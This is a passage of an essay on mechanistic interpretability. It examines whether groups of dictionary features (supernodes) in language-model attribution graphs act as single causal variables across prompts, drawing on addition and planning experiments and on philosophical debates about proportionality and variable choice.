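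The features that changed supernodes are more worrying. The Dallas and Oakland graphs share 148 features, and 29 of them are in different supernodes in the two graphs. Fifteen moved from "say Austin" to "say Sacramento", and four moved from "Texas" to "California". Birardi and Paulo count these changes as appropriate, and each label does suit its own graph. But a feature that is in "say Austin" on one prompt and "say Sacramento" on another probably promotes capitals or place names in general. Its presence alone can't determine which capital the model names, although its strength might. A researcher who tested the "say Austin" group from the Dallas graph on the Oakland prompt would find part of it active when the diagram implies that it should be off.

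One option is to build the group only from features that recur across prompts. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs to explain the output of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity from the model's internal state. They found that graphs for one concept share a core of features across prompts and differ at the periphery. A group built from that core would at least be active more often than one built from a single prompt.

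But features can recur for reasons mostly unrelated to the concept. In the Dallas and Oakland graphs, 119 features are in the same supernode in both and carry about half of each graph's total influence. Birardi and Paulo say that such features usually handle the structure of the prompt, including words like "is" and "of". The model may need them for any question in this form, regardless of the state.

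### Two-digit addition

Addition of small numbers is useful for studying transfer because researchers can check a feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with both numbers from 0 to 99, and it answered every one correctly. They charted each feature's activity across these prompts. A feature that responds to sums near a certain value appears as a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits appears as a grid.

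For 36 + 59, they grouped the features into boxes along parallel pathways. In their labels, an underscore stands for any earlier digits and "~" means "roughly":

- **Ones digit:** "_6" and "_9" feed a box for the combination "_6 + _9", which feeds "sum = _5".
- **Magnitude:** "~30" and "~59" feed boxes for rough combinations, which feed "sum ~92". There is also a pathway of intermediate precision.

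The pathways meet in "sum = _95", and the model outputs 95.

The "_6 + _9" box is necessary because a feature can't detect a sum directly from the two numbers. Before thresholding, a feature's input is one part that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Its inputs on four problems must therefore satisfy

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

If the feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums aren't 5. So the model first needs features for particular combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues call these lookup table features.

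As a result, some boxes in the diagram cover far more problems than others. Ten ordered pairs of last digits give a sum that ends in 5, and each pair occurs in 100 of the 10,000 problems, so "sum = _5" should apply to 1,000 problems. Only 100 problems have a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9. On 47 + 28, the "sum = _5" features get their input from "_7 + _8" features instead. A researcher could merge all the lookup features that lead to a final 5, and the larger group would cover all 1,000 problems, with different members active on different problems.

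Ameisen and colleagues tested the diagram for 36 + 59 by setting each group to the negative of its normal activations. Suppressing "_6" or "_9" also suppressed the rest of the ones-digit pathway but left the magnitude pathway mostly intact. Suppressing "~30" or "~59" suppressed the magnitude pathway but did not affect the ones digit. When they suppressed the "_6 + _9" features, the model's answers spread over a range of five. These results support the division into pathways, at least on this problem.

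The exact answers also fit the diagram, which implies only that the model should lose the correct last digit and still answer somewhere in the nineties. It answered 98 with "_6" suppressed and 91 with "_9" suppressed. The diagram doesn't include the rule that the model doubles the remaining digit, which fits only the 98. That one match is weak evidence for the rule, because an arbitrary rule would match the last digit one time in ten.

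So the rule's failure is better evidence about the intervention than about the groups. "_6" is one value of the variable "last digit of the first number". Making its features negative doesn't change the 6 to another digit, so the diagram gives no definite prediction for the answer.

A stricter test would be to replace the last-digit features of 36 with those the model has for 34. The answer to 36 + 59 should then change from 95 to 93, and any other answer would count against the group or the diagram.

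The 91 could still reflect a flaw in the "_9" box, which may lack some of the features for a final 9 or contain features that respond to 59 as a whole. Repeating the suppression on the other 99 problems with the same last digits, such as 16 + 29, would help. If suppressing "_6" always led to a final 8, the doubling rule would describe something real about that box, but if the last digit varied, the 98 would have been a coincidence.

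Ameisen and colleagues also looked beyond 36 + 59 by examining the connections among all features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems. Most of the connections made sense given the features' charts, and the network looked like a more general version of the diagram for 36 + 59. This is good evidence that the types of box carry over to other problems, although it comes from the transcoder's weights and not from editing the model on those problems.

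Those weights are the same on every prompt. They also leave out the effects that attention heads carry from one feature to another, which depend on where the model attends. Two members with parallel fixed weights could therefore have parallel effects on one prompt but not on another.

### Testing a group on new prompts

A transfer test needs predictions that the researcher makes before seeing the new results:

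1. Build the group on one set of prompts. Fix its members, the formula for its group value, and the layers and strength of the edits.
2. Choose new prompts that change one thing at a time, such as the city, the wording, the question or the language.
3. Predict the effect on each, and include some prompts on which the group should have no effect.
4. Report the results separately for each kind of prompt.

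An average can hide where a group fails. If a "Texas" group passes 80% of tests, it may pass most tests on every kind of prompt, or it may pass every test on four kinds and none on a fifth. ADAG loses the same information when it averages the similarity of two neurons over prompts. It might be more useful to report that the group acts as one variable in English questions about state capitals, but not in questions about state flags.

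Some experiments already use a fixed list of members. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, takes two sets of five features from a single graph and applies them unchanged to a grid of other prompts. In Birardi and Paulo's test of human-made groups, the features that redirected answers to Austin also came from a single graph, the one for Dallas. Those features evidently work on more than the prompt they came from, but the prompts differed only in the city they named, and the program searched for the best fields and strength on each one.

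When a dictionary has split a concept into many narrow features, a fixed list of them may be too strict. Researchers can instead fix a rule for choosing features and apply it to every prompt. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did this in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* for five of Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models, which have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" has already chosen the word "accountant".

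Their rule counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or its beginning) or had that word in at least five of the ten texts on which it was most active. They applied the rule to descriptions of 458 professions and objects. They set a model's planning features to zero on prompts it got right and multiplied them by five on prompts it got wrong.

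Zeroing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely. Boosting the same number of random active features didn't make it more likely. The effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held the model's other features fixed, so it also depended on features further downstream. The rule therefore picks out features with a predictable joint effect on many prompts.

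The effect had a limited range. Where the correct article was "a", the edits changed almost nothing. In a similar task of continuing a sentence with "is" or "are", the edits mattered only for "is". In a Spanish task with "el" and "la", they had little effect on either.

These gaps need different explanations. "A" is the more common article, and the models may choose it by default without using the planned word. If so, zeroing the planning features for "therapist" would have no effect on the article even if they act as one variable. In Spanish, the rule found few active planning features, so there was little to edit. A researcher who reports a failed transfer should also report how many of the group's features were active on the new prompt. Otherwise, readers can't tell a group that stopped acting as a unit from one that was mostly inactive.

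Hanna and Ameisen don't think the models use one general planning mechanism. When they replaced the rhyme features in a couplet, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme but didn't reliably write a line that led up to it. Even a rule for selecting features that works well for grammatical articles may select features with a different function in another task.

### Different simple models for different inputs

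When a group acts as one variable on only some inputs, an overall score is hard to interpret. Suppose 70% of swaps between pairs of inputs succeed. Every swap might have a 70% chance of success, or the simple causal model might be exactly right for 84% of inputs and fail whenever a pair includes one of the others (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7). In the second case, a researcher can identify the inputs where the group acts as one variable.

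*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looks for the largest set of inputs within which every swap succeeds in both directions. This gives a clear range, but a single failed swap keeps two inputs from being in the same set.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* relaxes this requirement and allows different simple models for different inputs. The researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which gives 1,000 possible problems. They used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total at every layer. The network kept the three numbers separate up to layer 4, and only the total remained by layer 11. Between these layers, several simple models were partly right, including one in which the network starts by adding the first two numbers. The researchers concluded that the network represents different quantities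 for different problems at the same layer.

Their program divides the problems among the simple models:

1. For each simple model, it ranks the inputs by how often swaps that involve them succeed.
2. It adds inputs to a set in that order, for as long as the average success rate within the set stays above a chosen threshold.
3. It assigns the largest set to its simple model, removes those inputs and repeats the process with the rest.
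4. It assigns any remaining inputs to a trivial model, which has no real intermediate step and so can't be wrong about one.

The researchers measure an explanation's strength by the share of inputs assigned a nontrivial model. This makes the trade-off between strength and accuracy explicit, because anyone can reach perfect accuracy by claiming nothing about most inputs.

They also tried the method on 64 logic problems, such as working out whether "not (not X and Y)" is true. When they required perfect accuracy, the individual models in one comparison covered at most 50% of the problems, while a combination covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%, while its individual models covered less than 50%. When they required only 80% accuracy, single models already covered every problem, so combining them did not increase coverage.

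These shares are probably somewhat optimistic. The program chooses the sets using the same swaps that determine their accuracy, and with only 64 problems, some of those results could be luck. The threshold applies only to swaps within a set, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy for swaps between inputs from different sets. To predict new cases, a researcher needs a rule for assigning them to sets. The paper gives an invented example in which the network adds in one order if the first number is at most 3 and in another if it is 4 to 6. A researcher could test such a rule on problems that weren't used to find it.

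The same approach would suit the "Texas" supernode, given the shortcut from Dallas to Austin. A combined explanation could use the two-step diagram for little-known towns and add the shortcut for famous cities. The researcher would have to define "famous" in advance, for example by how often a city appears in a large collection of text, and check the prediction on cities she hadn't used.

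## Can several different groupings be right at once?

Suppose three features add (2, 1), (4, 2) and (6, 3) per unit to two downstream quantities. These effects are parallel, so the features can share a box with the group value a1 + 2a2 + 3a3. If an analyst overlooked the third feature and boxed only the first two, with the value a1 + 2a2, that box would pass the same tests, as would a box of any other subset. All five ways to sort the three features into boxes, from one box for all of them to three boxes of one each, give a correct diagram. With ten parallel features, there are 115,975 correct diagrams.

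The tests can therefore show that two features shouldn't share a box, but they can't show that two features must share one. This does little harm here, because the five diagrams predict the same downstream effects for every edit and differ only in how much detail they keep. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats having several correct interpretations as unavoidable, because an interpretation depends on the chosen level of abstraction and any circuit (a subset of a network's parts that accounts for some behaviour) is trivially an interpretation of itself.

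Other groupings do conflict. Suppose a researcher measures only one downstream quantity, and three features add 2, 4 and 1 to it per unit. Every grouping passes the test because there is only one outcome. But the same features also add 1, 2 and 2 to a second quantity that she hasn't measured. Grouping the first feature with the third implies that she can trade one unit of the first for two of the third without changing anything, but this trade raises the second quantity by 3. Grouping the first feature with the second implies that she can trade two units of the first for one of the second, and this trade does leave both quantities unchanged. Her measurements can't distinguish the two groupings.

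### What else could set the boundary?

One option is to merge as much as the tests allow. If effects are exactly parallel, this gives a definite answer, because two effects that are parallel to a third are parallel to each other. Real effects are only roughly parallel, so merging can give more than one answer. Suppose features may share a group if their effects have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and three features' effects point at 0, 20 and 40 degrees. The middle feature's effect has a similarity of 0.94 to each of the other two, but those two have a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. There are then two largest possible groups, and the middle feature could go in either.

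Choosing the smallest group that is enough to produce the behaviour doesn't work much better. If any three of five "Texas" features are enough to produce "Austin", ten groups tie for smallest. Philosophers have a similar puzzle about a sledgehammer that flattens a chestnut. Half of the sledgehammer would have been enough, but it seems odd to call any particular half the real cause.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through the simplest case. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. If we judge a circuit only by whether it gives the right output with everything else set to zero, then A alone, B alone, and both together all pass. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

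Intervening on one node at a time distinguishes the circuits. If X is 1 and we set A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit containing only A outputs 0. The circuit containing only B fails in the same way when we set B to 0. Only the circuit with both nodes always matches the full network. Even so, we could draw A and B as two boxes or as one box with the value "at least one is on", and both diagrams would predict the output correctly.

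A third option is to prefer groups that stay the same across inputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows why this isn't enough by itself. Circuits made of large components recurred across examples of a task, but ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to their tasks but varied between examples. A rule that rewarded only stability would favour general-purpose features, like those for "is" and "of" that recur in the Dallas and Oakland graphs. Stability also depends on the method used to find the group. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which paraphrasing the prompts markedly changed the circuits a standard method found.

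Finally, researchers could choose whichever valid group suits their question. A single "Texas" group is enough to explain how the model gets from Dallas to Austin, but someone who wants to remove one faulty feature needs to see the features separately. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* defends a version of this view for science in general, arguing that scientists should justify their variables by the limits of their measurements, data and modelling techniques. This describes work on supernodes fairly well, since an analyst can group only the features that a dictionary contains. But these limits do more to explain why someone chose a variable than to show that the choice was right.

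### Causes that are neither too specific nor too general

Philosophers have long debated how detailed a cause should be. Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including enough to bring the effect about and nothing more. In one of his examples, a pigeon called Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets, pecks at a scarlet one. *Proportionality* (2021) distinguishes two claims he makes about this case. The weaker is that "the red colour caused the peck" is preferable to "the scarlet colour caused the peck". The stronger is that the statement about scarlet is false.

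The precise definition of proportionality uses screening off, which Yablo defines in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. One possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Sophie would still have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet, so red screens off scarlet. A proportional cause screens off every more specific version of itself, and no more general version screens it off. Yablo mainly wanted to answer the worry that brain states leave nothing for mental states to cause. If you would still have winced had the same pain occurred through a different brain state, the pain is more proportional to the wince than the brain state is.

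The same reasoning favours group values over individual activations. Suppose two "Texas" features have activations 5 and 3, and the model's score for "Austin" would have been the same with 4 and 4. Given the total of 8, the exact pair then makes no difference to the score. By conditional irrelevance an analyst may use the total instead of the pair, and by proportionality she should. Under proportionality, the right level of detail also depends on the effect. If any total above 6 produces the answer "Austin", then "above 6" is a more proportional cause of that answer than "exactly 8".

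Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, argues that proportionality, as Woodward formulates it, either fails to select a level or selects an absurdly general one. A causal variable needs at least two values, so citing "scarlet" as a cause requires naming an alternative. If the alternative is cyan, the variable lines up perfectly with the effect, because a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at scarlet and not at cyan. "Red or not red" lines up equally well, so proportionality doesn't favor it over "scarlet or cyan".

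We could also require the variable to cover every way the effect might come about. "Red or not red" would then be better than "scarlet or cyan". But Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum, so the most complete variable would be "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" against "none of these", which no scientist would use.

The equivalent for a language model is a box for "anything that makes it answer Austin", containing the "Texas" features and the shortcut from Dallas. This is the strongest objection to proportionality as a way of choosing groups, but it only works if we consider one effect at a time. The "Texas" features would also help with a question about the state flag, and the shortcut wouldn't, so the box fails once the explanation covers both questions. According to *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a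 survey of the debate, Yablo himself suggested that events should have many causes and many effects. Other philosophers require the different ways of realising a cause to be similar, but disagree about what counts as similar. For features, we could use the cosine similarity of their effects, although someone would still have to choose the outcomes and the threshold.

The survey also discusses variables that look like causes only because they vary with the real ones. The sound a coin makes when it hits the floor depends on its size and shape, but its monetary value varies with them, so value looks like a proportional cause too. In the same way, a researcher could include a feature in the "Texas" group because it is always active alongside the others, even though it does nothing. This problem is much easier to handle in a network, because ablating that feature alone is easier than changing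 a coin's value without changing the coin.

### Choosing variables by what we can change

In 2016 Woodward proposed choosing variables by asking how scientists could use them. According to the survey's summary of his criteria, a variable should be a well-defined target for a single intervention, and two variables should stay separate if we can set them independently and they work through distinct pathways. These criteria separate the two causes of Sophie's pecking, because we can show her a red target without tickling her chin, and the two make her peck by different routes.

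The criteria are harder to apply to features because, according to the survey, they require a precise account of what counts as one intervention or one pathway. A researcher can steer five features with a single command or set each one separately. Whether two features use distinct pathways depends on how she has grouped the features downstream. Suppose one "Texas" feature promotes "say Austin" through one later feature, and a second "Texas" feature does so through another. The two "Texas" features have separate pathways, but if she merges the later features, they share one.

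An even more basic question is whether interventions can single out one set of variables at all. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, considers two particles that don't affect each other, with positions P1 and P2. We can describe the same system with two other variables:

C = 2P1 + P2

D = P1 + 2P2

Nothing is lost, because we can work out the positions from C and D. Suppose P1 is 2 and P2 is 3, so C is 7 and D is 8. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6, so it is an intervention on two variables in the new description. Conversely, lowering C from 7 to 4 while holding D at 8 means moving the first particle from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4. A simple intervention in either description looks like a coordinated change in the other.

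Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear causal models in general and asks whether interventions or a preference for simplicity could help us choose. (Grue is an invented colour from a classic puzzle about which categories we should use to make predictions.) He describes the difficulty as quite general. Simplicity helps in some cases, such as another of Spirtes's examples, where A causes B but B does not cause A. Mixing A and B in the same way turns the single arrow into a loop in which the two new variables affect each other, so most people would prefer the original description. Simplicity does not help with the two particles, because neither description has any arrows between its variables. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (2022) looks for statistically independent components in the data to detect badly defined variables. This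 would count against C and D, which have a correlation of 0.8 in Spirtes's example. But it could not single out the positions, because they follow normal distributions with equal variances, and many other mixtures of them are exactly as independent.

The best objection is that some interventions are more local than others. The particles are in different places, and no reliable mechanism could change C while holding D fixed, because it would have to coordinate two distant particles instantly. Spirtes accepts that this objection may hold for particles. He replies that many variables we care about, such as inflation and GDP, don't occupy separate places, and that a real drug might well change total cholesterol while leaving the difference between its two parts unchanged.

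Language models are closer to the second kind of case. A computer stores each neuron's activation separately, but a variable that helps explain the network can span several neurons. In Geiger and colleagues' tiny network, changing what the network represents about one input means editing both hidden units. If we allowed only edits to single neurons, we would have to reject the variables that best explain that network. Editing a dictionary feature also changes many stored numbers at once.

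### Counting rival explanations

The philosophical examples show that rival descriptions are possible. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines how many descriptions fit a trained network, using networks small enough to check nearly everything. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

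In the first of two searches, they removed parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each circuit that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the activity of each remaining neuron. They found 85 circuits and 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

In the second approach, the researchers started with an algorithm and looked for sets of neurons that could hold its intermediate steps. There are many ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers used interchange interventions to test two of 56 possible formulas. Both got perfect scores, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

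As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect fits for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such fit, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger and trained on far more tasks, so it is hard to extrapolate from these results to them.

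The total of 45,543 also overstates the problem for supernodes, because it comes from matching gates to recorded activity without changing any neuron to see whether the gate predicts the result. The 159 fits are more troubling because they passed swap tests. However, XOR has only four inputs, so apart from some random noise there are only 16 ordered pairs of inputs to swap between, which gives a wrong grouping few chances to fail. Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits in their larger experiments to save computation, so those circuit counts are too low. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

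Better tests can rule out some competing groupings. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, one of a series of posts about a toy network, compares circuits by moving activations between runs. Several circuits scored perfectly on tests of whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Only one scored highest on tests that measured how much the rest of the network contributed, but versions of this circuit with the same neurons and different connections still tied.

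### Evidence from language models

Several studies from 2026 suggest that the problem also occurs in real language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. This is possible because different sets of parts can add up to nearly the same score. If five parts contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an answer's score, the 5 and the 1 add up to 6, as do the 4 and the 2. With a huge number of possible combinations, near-matches are inevitable, and a near-match is enough if the right answer leads by a reasonable margin. Reproducing an answer is a weak test, though. The circuit made of the 4 and the 2 leaves out the part that contributes 5, but ablating that part would show that it matters.

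*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found several valid circuits for the same behaviour in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It leaves open whether circuits made of dictionary features have the same problem, the case that matters most for supernodes.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides the closest test of a group's boundary, using three families of pretrained models answering ordinary questions. The researchers tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical demonstration would report. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This makes sense if the test is whether editing a group changes the answer, because almost any edit can change the answer when the model is nearly undecided. To find out whether a "Texas" group is special, a researcher should therefore test it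 on prompts where the model strongly favours "Austin".

Choosing between two groups may hardly matter if they do the same job, but if they don't, an explanation based on one could be wrong about the other. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes earlier work in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation. When the paper varied seven choices in its own analysis, however, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

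### What kind of thing is a group?

When several groupings pass the test, we can choose between them for convenience. If five ways of grouping three features predict equally well, preferring one can't be a discovery about the model, and we may as well choose the most readable. But convenience doesn't justify a grouping that fails, such as one that combines features with effects (2, 1) and (1, 2). A reader who sees an arrow from "Texas" to "say Austin" will also expect to be able to change the second by changing the first, whatever the person who drew the arrow intended.

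Patel and colleagues treat their groups as hypotheses for later testing. The best argument for this is that a program can easily group the features in a thousand graphs, most of which nobody will examine closely, and a wrong guess does little damage if someone checks it before relying on it. But people may rely on a guess before anyone checks it. *Explanation Multiplicity* considers circuit explanations that companies might file with a regulator, and concludes that such evidence doesn't hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. Calling a group a hypothesis also leaves open what the group would be if it passed the test.

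On an interventionist view, a group that passes the test is a real variable. As Franklin-Hall describes Woodward's account, one variable causes another if some possible intervention on the first changes the second, and the variables don't have to be natural or fundamental. Groupings at different levels can therefore both be right. A car's speed of exactly 50 mph and its speed of over 30 mph can both cause the same crash, and similarly a group of three parallel features and a group of two of them can both be real. The XOR network is a harder case, because two algorithms with different intermediate steps both passed every swap. An interventionist can reply that those swaps were too few to count as "the right interventions". That seems correct to me as a matter of arithmetic, but it means the next experiment could refute any group.

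 That is also true of most scientific claims.

On the strictest view, a grouping counts as a variable only if no other grouping passes the same tests. An explanation should describe how this network gets its answer. If two incompatible explanations pass the same tests, the evidence gives no reason to prefer either, and an analyst will tend to report the one she expected. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, but they point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. Requiring complete uniqueness would also rule out the three parallel features, because any two of them pass as well.

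It is more reasonable to require uniqueness only among groupings that conflict. If two groupings predict different results for some edit, a researcher should make that edit before calling either group a variable. If they predict the same result for every edit, she can use whichever is more helpful. This keeps most of the interventionist view, and it means that a "Texas" group can be real even if a colleague identifies a smaller group within it.
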